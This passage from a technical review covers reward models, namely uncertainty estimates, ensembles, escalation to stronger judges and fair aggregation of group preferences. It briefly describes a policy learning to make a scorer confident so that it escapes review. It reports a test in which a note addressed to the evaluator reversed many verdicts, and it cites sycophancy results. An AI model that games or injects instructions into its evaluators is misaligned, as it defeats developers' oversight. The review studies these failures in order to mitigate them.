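### Better estimates of uncertainty

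A penalty would be easier to aim if reward models could distinguish a lack of training data from real variation in preferences. Hahami and colleagues recommend that reward models output a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number, but that distribution can be wide for either reason.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, measure the variation in preferences. Their reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

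$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore add two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the model predicts that an answer passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(q_i)$, then

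$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the first 98% of the time instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 0.5.

After training on one dataset with split votes, the standard reward model was 71.7% accurate on RewardBench, and the versions with threshold labels reached 78.4% to 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from the labels themselves, which other AI models supplied. In best-of-n, ranking answers by a lower quantile of the predicted scores selected answers that the gold model scored higher. This supports caution on average, but the spread measures differences between people, so a low quantile also penalizes answers that some people like and others don't.

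*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further in that direction by discounting rewards both when models disagree and when annotators do. It tests this only in a grid world and on simulated robots, with artificial annotators.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate the lack of data instead. Their reward model compares two answers directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points. It calculates an uncertainty $u$ that is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and larger for less familiar pairs. It then divides the predicted lead of one answer over the other by $u$.

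Dividing the lead by $u$ can shrink it but never reverse it. If the dialect answer leads by 0.3 and $u$ is 1.4, the lead becomes 0.21, whereas the minimum put this answer behind. However, an exploit with a lead of 5 and the same $u$ would still lead by 3.6, so a developer needs another way to stop it. A high $u$ also doesn't show that an answer is bad, because dialect and specialist text may have a high $u$ only because the training data contain little of it.

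Any of these estimates can be less reliable for some groups than for others. A scorer is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an AI judge must be well calibrated to ask for help at the right times, and notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably.

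Some newer scorers are well calibrated on average. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 fast models that answer a fixed-choice question with a probability and write no text. The best had an average calibration error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 8.7 for four AI judges that write out their verdicts.

An overall average can hide a problem for a small group. Suppose a scorer reports 80% confidence in every case, and 90% of the cases are in standard English and 10% in dialect. If it is right 81% of the time on standard English and 71% on dialect, it is right 80% of the time overall. Its calibration looks perfect, although it is nine points overconfident on dialect. Developers need to check each group separately to find this. About 400 reviewed comparisons per group would measure accuracy with a standard error of about two points.

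### Better scorers

A more expensive approach is to make the reward models' errors less alike. Afrin and Shihab show how much this could help when a developer picks the answer with the highest mean score from $n$ draws. Under their assumptions, the expected loss of quality compared with the best of those answers is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v \ln n}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right)$$

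where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one model, $k$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With five models, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces this limit by about 35%. Going from five models to twenty at a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by only 2%.

Measuring the correlation requires an outside standard of quality, but random errors in that standard can look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that using two standards with independent errors removes this distortion, and they suggest pairing an exact check with a separate AI judge.

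Varied models also disagree more, so they work better with the mean than with the minimum. If the models' errors are normally distributed, lowering their correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 doubles the minimum's average deduction. A developer who diversifies the ensemble and keeps the minimum may therefore stop more exploits but also reject more good answers.

Using different model families doesn't guarantee enough variety. The four evaluators whose average failed in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* came from four different families.

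WARM, a 2024 method, averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which avoids the extra compute of running an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes weight averaging as a way to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar text. If the original weights are close together, the combined model's score is roughly the mean of the original scores. It therefore avoids the reduction in score that comes from taking the minimum, but keeps any error that the models share. The models must also have the same design and usually the same starting point, which limits their variety. Because the combined model gives only one score, a developer can no longer see when the original models disagreed.

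Collecting preference data from under-represented speakers and specialists could reduce errors that every reward model makes, which no aggregation rule can do. Random collection is inefficient because if 2% of prompts are in a dialect, a developer needs 50,000 comparisons to get 1,000 in it. Choosing comparisons by how much the models disagree may not help either, since Gleave and Irving found it no better than choosing at random. Developers can instead recruit dialect speakers to write prompts and judge the answers, and pay specialists to do the same in their fields.

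Dialect speakers' choices would also show whether they want replies in dialect, which no measure of disagreement can show. But the data will help only if people have good dialect or specialist answers to choose from. It may also take a lot of data, because reward models keep some of their pretraining biases even after training on tens of thousands of comparisons.

### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons. When their uncertainty estimate $u$ exceeded a threshold, the system sent the pair of answers to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

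| Share of pairs sent | Sent by uncertainty | Sent at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 24.1% of pairs to the stronger judge brought two-thirds of the possible gain. For every 100 pairs sent, correct verdicts rose by about 14, compared with about four when the system chose pairs at random. The uncertainty estimate therefore found cases where the stronger judge was useful.

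The effect on the trained policy was smaller. The policy won 29.8% of Arena-Hard comparisons when 18.3% of pairs were sent during training, compared with 28.1% when none were sent and 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen pairs were sent.

More recent experiments used newer judges. Subramanian sent fast scorers' least confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did the same with GPT-6. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a compressed 0.6-billion-parameter reward model passed some of its best-of-32 choices to an 8-billion-parameter one.

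| Source | Test | Share sent | First scorer alone | With help | Stronger judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | RM-Bench | 26.7% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 88.1% |
| Subramanian | LLMBar | 17% | About 87% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Subramanian | JudgeBench | 41% | 81–82% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | JudgeBench | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| *The Vulnerability Window* | 1,000 problems | 25.3% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 81.8% |

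The share of cases a system needs to send on depends on the task and the first scorer. LLMBar tests whether a response follows instructions, while JudgeBench often requires the judge to work out which answer is correct. A weak first scorer makes many mistakes and is worse at recognizing them, so it has to send on more cases.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives the average cost per case as $1 + cf$, where the first scorer costs 1 unit per case, the stronger judge costs $c$ units, and $f$ is the share of cases sent to the judge. If the judge costs 20 units, sending it 24.1% of cases costs 5.8 units per case, 71% less than using the judge for everything. Sending it 65% costs 14 units, only 30% less.

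Disputed cases take longer to judge, so sending them can take more time than their share of the data suggests. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, nearly half of the 1,113 seconds for sending them all. Human specialists cost far more. A developer who sends 2% of 100,000 comparisons to specialists at $10 per comparison would pay $20,000.

Asking for help when reward models disagree moves the burden of the disagreement from the user to the developer. If the models are less certain about answers in dialect or on specialist topics, those answers get more scrutiny instead of a lower score. A fixed review budget would weaken this benefit, because some disputed answers would go unchecked.

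### When the stronger judge doesn't help

A stronger judge is useful only if it is right more often on the cases it receives. *Pyramid MoA* (2026) turns this into a rule. If the first scorer is wrong with probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, the judge is right with probability $P_{\text{judge}}$, a correct verdict is worth $U$ and asking costs $C$, then asking pays when

$$P_{\text{fail}} > \frac{C}{U} + (1 - P_{\text{judge}})$$

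Suppose asking the judge costs 2% of the value of a correct verdict. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the developer should ask whenever the first scorer has more than a 12% chance of being wrong. If the judge is right only 75% of the time on dialect, the threshold for dialect rises to 27%. A judge that is less accurate on dialect therefore leaves dialect speakers with more uncorrected errors, even if the developer applies the rule perfectly.

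This advantage isn't guaranteed. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested the approach on marking students' work. With Claude models, sending 7% of cases to the larger model brought accuracy close to that model's own. With Gemini models, the system saved 81% of the cost but remained less accurate than the larger model, because the smaller model's confidence predicted its errors poorly. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined judgments about whether sources support a claim and found that when AI judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the final human decision.

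Differences in taste are another limit. Xu and colleagues send a stronger judge only the pairs that look unfamiliar, because it can make up for missing data but can't settle a comparison on which people really differ.

Confident mistakes never reach the stronger judge, even when a whole ensemble shares them. Sending the judge a small random sample from each group, including cases where the models agree, would reveal such errors. A policy could also learn to fool the first scorer into being confident, so that its responses are never sent to the stronger judge. Subramanian tested fast models by adding a note to the worse response, addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed between 17% and 49% of correct verdicts for nine of the 14 models, and under 5% for the other five.

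### Reference answers and exact checks

A reference answer can make a cheap scorer much better on questions with one correct answer. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference per prompt, then asked 14 fast models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of them scored 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, close to the strongest judges. Scoring 16 responses this way with one of the fast models cost half a cent per prompt, compared with 13 cents for Claude Opus 5.5.

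The same method may penalize good but unusual answers. On RewardBench 2, where the scorer picks the best of four responses to a wider range of prompts, the four best fast models did worse when given a reference answer. One fell from 87.0% to 81.8%, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same prompts. A good poem or an original solution needn't match the reference, and a correct specialist answer won't match if the model that wrote the reference answered incorrectly.

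Exact checks avoid this problem where they exist. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics without an answer key. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. A separate system then tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof succeeds, only solutions with that answer earn a reward. This takes one check per group of solutions, and the models were as accurate as those trained with an answer key.

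If the proof attempt fails, the method penalizes the most common answer and favors the second most common. This prevents the policy from learning an unproved consensus, but it can also penalize a correct answer that the system failed to translate into Lean. The method works only for questions whose answers a computer can check, which excludes most medical advice and all creative writing.

### Do human reviewers share the bias?

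Reward models learn largely from human judgments, so people may make the same mistakes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured a preference for familiar text in human raters. A reviewer who doesn't know a dialect may also mistake its grammar for errors. But a low mark for dialect doesn't always reflect prejudice, since dialect speakers themselves rated the standard English chatbot highest in Finch and colleagues' test.

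A biased reviewer can do more damage than a biased reward model. Averaging an ensemble's scores dilutes one model's error, but a reviewer's verdict usually replaces the scores. Xu and colleagues treat the stronger judge's verdict as almost certain. If that means 99% certain, the verdict counts as a 4.6-point lead, compared with the 0.3-point lead of the better dialect answer in the earlier example.

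Developers can test for this bias by writing the same answer in two dialects and showing each version to different reviewers. If reviewers approve 80% of the standard versions, detecting a five-point drop for the other dialect would take about 1,100 reviews of each version. Fluent dialect speakers should write or check the translations, because reviewers might otherwise react to unnatural spelling. For specialist answers, developers can have two experts review the same case independently to see how often they disagree.

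## What should happen when people want different things?

If a system knows what a user wants, it can often provide it without anyone else giving anything up. This is true of most choices of dialect, style and level of detail. When many people must share one answer, developers have to decide whether to serve the average person, protect the worst-off group or represent each view in proportion to its support. Researchers have tested methods for protecting groups mainly on small models and simulated people.

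### The lowest score and the worst-off group

The minimum rule and a group minimum can have opposite effects, despite their similar names. The minimum rule lowers the scores of answers that reward models disagree about. A group minimum measures how well each group of people is served and favors the worst-off group.

Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another, and the groups value two answers differently.

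| Answer | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average | Group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Averaging across people picks A, while taking the minimum across groups picks B. An ordinary ensemble wouldn't help the smaller group. If five reward models all learn from everyone's pooled comparisons, each learns that 90% of people prefer A, so taking the lowest score picks A too. If B is written in a style that the models score erratically, taking the lowest score pushes B down further.

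The minimum rule also applies to each answer separately, while a group minimum can apply to each group's average over many answers. In the earlier political example, each side values its own answer at 2, the other side's at −1 and an evasive answer at 0.3, so the minimum rule picks the evasive answer. A policy that gives each side's answer half the time averages 0.5 for each group, so a group minimum over averages ranks it above always giving the evasive answer.

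### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the group minimum into a training method. Its goal is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. The method doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group:

- Choose a number of groups and start one reward model for each.
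- Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
- Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
- Train the policy in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise it.

The motivation for conservative aggregation is that a single reward model serves small groups badly. When two simulated groups contributed equally, a single model predicted the choices of one with 67% accuracy and the other with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

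In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The training data came from 60 simulated users in two groups, and after four rounds the method had assigned every user to the correct group. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows win rates for three pairs of groups.

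| Pair | Group | MaxMin | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| | B (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| | B (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| | B (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The large gaps in the last column overstate the method's benefit. MaxMin appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with the single model that was too. In that comparison, group B gains 2 to 8 points and group A gains 1 to 2. All six differences favor MaxMin, but none is convincing alone because, with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

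### Group-robust preference optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method adds each group's name to the prompt and computes a loss for how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. Training then minimizes the largest of these losses.

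To do this, the method gives each group a weight. After each comparison from group $g$, it multiplies that group's weight by

$$\exp\left(\eta \cdot \text{loss} \cdot \frac{N}{N_g}\right)$$

and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from the group. The last factor makes up for small groups appearing less often. If one group's loss stays 0.2 above another's and $\eta = 0.1$, its weight grows to about seven times the other's in 100 steps. The policy then learns more from that group's comparisons.

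In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with ordinary training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Egypt had 570 questions and Japan had 712, both more than China's 309, so a group can fare badly for reasons other than its size.

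Because each prompt names the country, the policy can give a different answer for each one. The experiment therefore tests how to divide the model's learning between groups, not how to choose one answer for all of them. It also treats each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which hides the views of people there who prefer a different answer.

### Objections to protecting the worst-off group

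Under the group minimum, a slight gain for a small group can outweigh a large loss for everyone else. Suppose answer C is worth 0.21 to everyone. Ranking answers by the group minimum puts C above A, so nine-tenths of users lose 0.79 points each to give the rest 0.01. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be "overly conservative" and offer a setting that trades worst-case for average performance. In the original example, using a blend of the average and the group minimum leads to B only if the group minimum gets more than about 31% of the weight.

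Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together, is another compromise. It picks B over A if the smaller group makes up more than 22% of users. The average picks B only above 37.5%, and the group minimum picks B however small the group is. Nash welfare also rejects C in the example with a 10% minority.

As in the earlier college example, comparing groups' rewards requires a common zero point, which preference data don't provide. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the starting policy, but they would still have to assume that a point means the same to both groups. Ramesh and colleagues' loss avoids the zero-point problem because it depends only on score differences within a group. But it measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how satisfied its members are. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, its loss can't fall below 0.69, so the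 group may keep a high weight without benefiting from it.

Someone must also decide how to group people. MaxMin's clustering worked on simulated users with clear-cut preferences, but real people may be harder to group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrowly defined groups may have too little data for training.

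Noisy estimates for small groups are a further problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin served a minority worse as its share of the data shrank. The paper's alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons, then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait. In one test, the minority wanted film reviews to be positive and short, while the majority only wanted them short. In the other, both groups wanted correct mathematics solutions, but the minority wanted them explained step by step and the majority wanted them brief. The table shows the minority's average score.

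| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, training on the groups' true scores gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority had little data. On mathematics, sharing did worse than MaxMin once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, perhaps because the groups had less in common. The MaxMin results on mathematics rise and fall unevenly, which suggests a lot of chance variation between runs.

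Mukherjee and colleagues present a proof that the error in every group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows. As stated, this can't hold for a group that contributed no comparisons, since the dataset would contain no information about that group's weights. Pooling data reduces how much a small group must supply, but the group still has to supply some.

Another follow-up, *MPO* (2025), combines preferences by post-processing. It notes that the minimum across groups equals a weighted average with the least favorable weights. This resembles the game that Hahami and colleagues used to explain conservative aggregation, except that the opponent here shifts weight between groups of people instead of reward models.

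Taking the minimum across groups doesn't by itself protect against exploits. In each round, MaxMin trains the policy on one group's reward model, and if that group is small, its model may be the least accurate. A developer could train several reward models for each group, combine their scores with a rule that resists exploits, and then compare the groups. That would keep caution about scoring errors separate from fairness between people, though it would need more data and compute.

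### Matching the share of people

An ensemble can also represent disagreement without defining any groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of its reward functions that prefer one matches the share of people who do. Some functions can count for more than others. If $\hat p$ is the ensemble's share and $p^*$ is the share of people, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

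$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another. A single reward function must rank one answer above the other, so it represents the split as 100 to 0, with a squared error of at least 0.09. Two reward functions that rank the answers in opposite orders, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, match the split exactly.

A small ensemble can be fairly accurate. If we could copy the preferences of $k$ people picked at random, the expected squared error would be $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. Eight people would therefore give a typical error of at most 18 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one in steps:

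- Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, instead of on the majority's choice.
- Measure the gap between the real share and the ensemble's share for each pair.
- Train another reward model to predict those gaps.
- Add it to the ensemble, adjust all the weights to reduce the squared error, and repeat.

Researchers built ensembles of eight 8-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human annotators. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible with any single ranking, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models also differed in how they ranked answers.

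An ordinary reward model can also express a 70–30 split, by scoring one answer 0.85 points higher than the other. The advantage of the calibrated ensemble is that developers can train a separate policy on each reward function and choose among the resulting policies.

The reward functions may not correspond to real groups of people. If two questions each split people evenly, the vote shares are the same whether there are two camps that disagree on both questions or four camps, one for each combination of views.

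A calibrated ensemble may contain a reward function with extreme views. The researchers therefore give each function a disagreement score, the chance that it contradicts a random person about a random pair of answers. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the best achievable score plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that removing all outliers leaves a squared error of at most

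$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta - 1}\right)^2$$

This guarantee is weak at realistic values. In the Reddit data, 16% of annotators disagreed with the majority on average, so no function can score below 0.16. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$, a function counts as an outlier only if it contradicts people more than 88% of the time. The guaranteed error after removal is 0.36, while assuming an even split on every pair would give an error of at most 0.25.

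Removing outliers this way is still gentler on minorities than taking the lowest score. The disagreement score covers all kinds of answers, so a reward function that differs from most people's preferences only on dialect would probably stay in the ensemble.

### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Ordinary preference training ranks answers by their average win rate. In the earlier political example, this put the evasive answer first, even though 51% of people preferred one side's answer to either alternative.

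Many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, a seemingly minor step that can reverse this result. According to the social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, it amounts to ranking answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The 51% side's answer beats both others, so it now comes first.

Ordinary training also violates clone robustness, the condition that adding a near-copy of an answer shouldn't change the result much. Suppose the policy generates nine paraphrases of the 51% side's answer, one evasive answer, and one answer from the other side. The paraphrases now average 50.2% and the evasive answer 50.1%, so their order flips even though nobody's opinion has changed.

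One remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and the choice of measure matters for dialect. If the measure treats dialect as a surface difference, a reply in dialect and its standard version count as near-copies, and the method gives them nearly the same reward. That would prevent a penalty for dialect, but it would also hide a real preference for it.

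Unanimity is a more basic condition. It requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Training satisfies this when each answer's score can be set independently. But a real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and researchers have proved that unanimity can then fail. Common kinds of comparison can influence the parameters so much that the model reverses a preference everyone shares. The proof shows only that such reversals are possible, but they seem most likely for rare kinds of text.

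Maximal lotteries are an alternative that chooses probabilities instead of a single winner. No other mixture of answers beats the chosen mixture more than half the time. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, although adding near-copies can.

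A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average benefit than this method. But it doesn't protect minorities, because if one answer beats every other by a majority, however narrow, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. In the political example, it would always give the answer that the 51% prefer.

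Rules that protect the worst-off also need more information than most preference data contain. If each person makes one comparison and the results split evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases. Recording which comparisons came from the same person is therefore a simple step toward fairer aggregation.

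### Adapting, presenting several views, or sampling

When people disagree, a system can adapt to the user, present several views, or sample answers in proportion to their support. The next table uses the values for A and B above to compare adapting and sampling with giving everyone the same answer.

| What the system does | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
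| Gives everyone B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Samples A 90% of the time | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Adapts to the user | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.97 |

Adapting is at least as good as the other approaches for both groups, so it is the natural choice when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Dialect is a clear case, because under sampling, someone who wants a reply in dialect would get one only as often as the average user wants one.

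Knowing what the user wants is difficult. In Finch and colleagues' test, dialect speakers rated a standard English chatbot highest, so writing in dialect isn't a request for dialect replies. Asking users or following their explicit instructions is safer than guessing. Once the user has said what they want, the reward models only have to score how well each answer meets that request. If their scores still differ, the cause is probably error, and the developer can use the remedies for error.

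Adapting to a group label is riskier. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that naming a group in a prompt can trigger a stereotype. A model whose answers change with the label may therefore not represent the group faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the model's answers with those of real group members. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, to check that the model doesn't invent differences.

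Adapting to each user on shared questions of value can become flattery. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a system can reflect a wide range of views across its users while agreeing with each of them, so that nobody meets a serious opposing view. They want models to acknowledge the limits of any view they express, point out real conflicts and change position only for a reason, not because the user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute what counts as a good reason.

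Presenting several views therefore suits questions such as whether a city should expand car-free streets. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold four views and an answer presents five, three of them real, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Measuring coverage alone would reward a system for making up extra positions. Their review includes 29 papers that specify both a goal and a population, but none tests whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup.

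A list of views is less useful to someone making a personal decision. Someone who wants career advice that considers their duties to their parents should get it, even though others would weigh those duties differently.

Sampling works well for creative requests, where variety is valuable and a user can easily ask again, but it works poorly for questions of value, because each person sees one view without learning that others exist. Matching the overall shares can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 50%.

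### Preferences a system shouldn't accommodate

Some preferences may not deserve accommodation, no matter how many people hold them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that no user's or group's preferences should override these limits. Within them, they support adapting language and register, and presenting a range of views on legitimate tradeoffs such as growth versus conservation. This would clearly include adapting to a user's dialect.

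Kazeev and Phan point out that many widely held preferences conflict with what AI developers publicly endorse. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In a European survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. A system that helped people act on such norms could make the norms harder to change. Kazeev and Phan also note that people say they want honest answers but often reward agreement, so training on approval can undermine what users say they value.

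One objection is that the floor reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be tested against something external, as accuracy can be against reality and competence against results, whereas views on gender roles can't. But the floor doesn't clearly exclude one of their own examples, physical punishment of children at home, which is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy covers the evidence that it harms children, but putting the child's welfare above the parent's wishes is a further value judgment.

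Developers who use a group minimum need to decide before training which requests to exclude from the comparison between groups. Otherwise, if one group of annotators wants help with fraud and the policy refuses, that group may have the lowest average reward, and the method would then train the policy to satisfy it.
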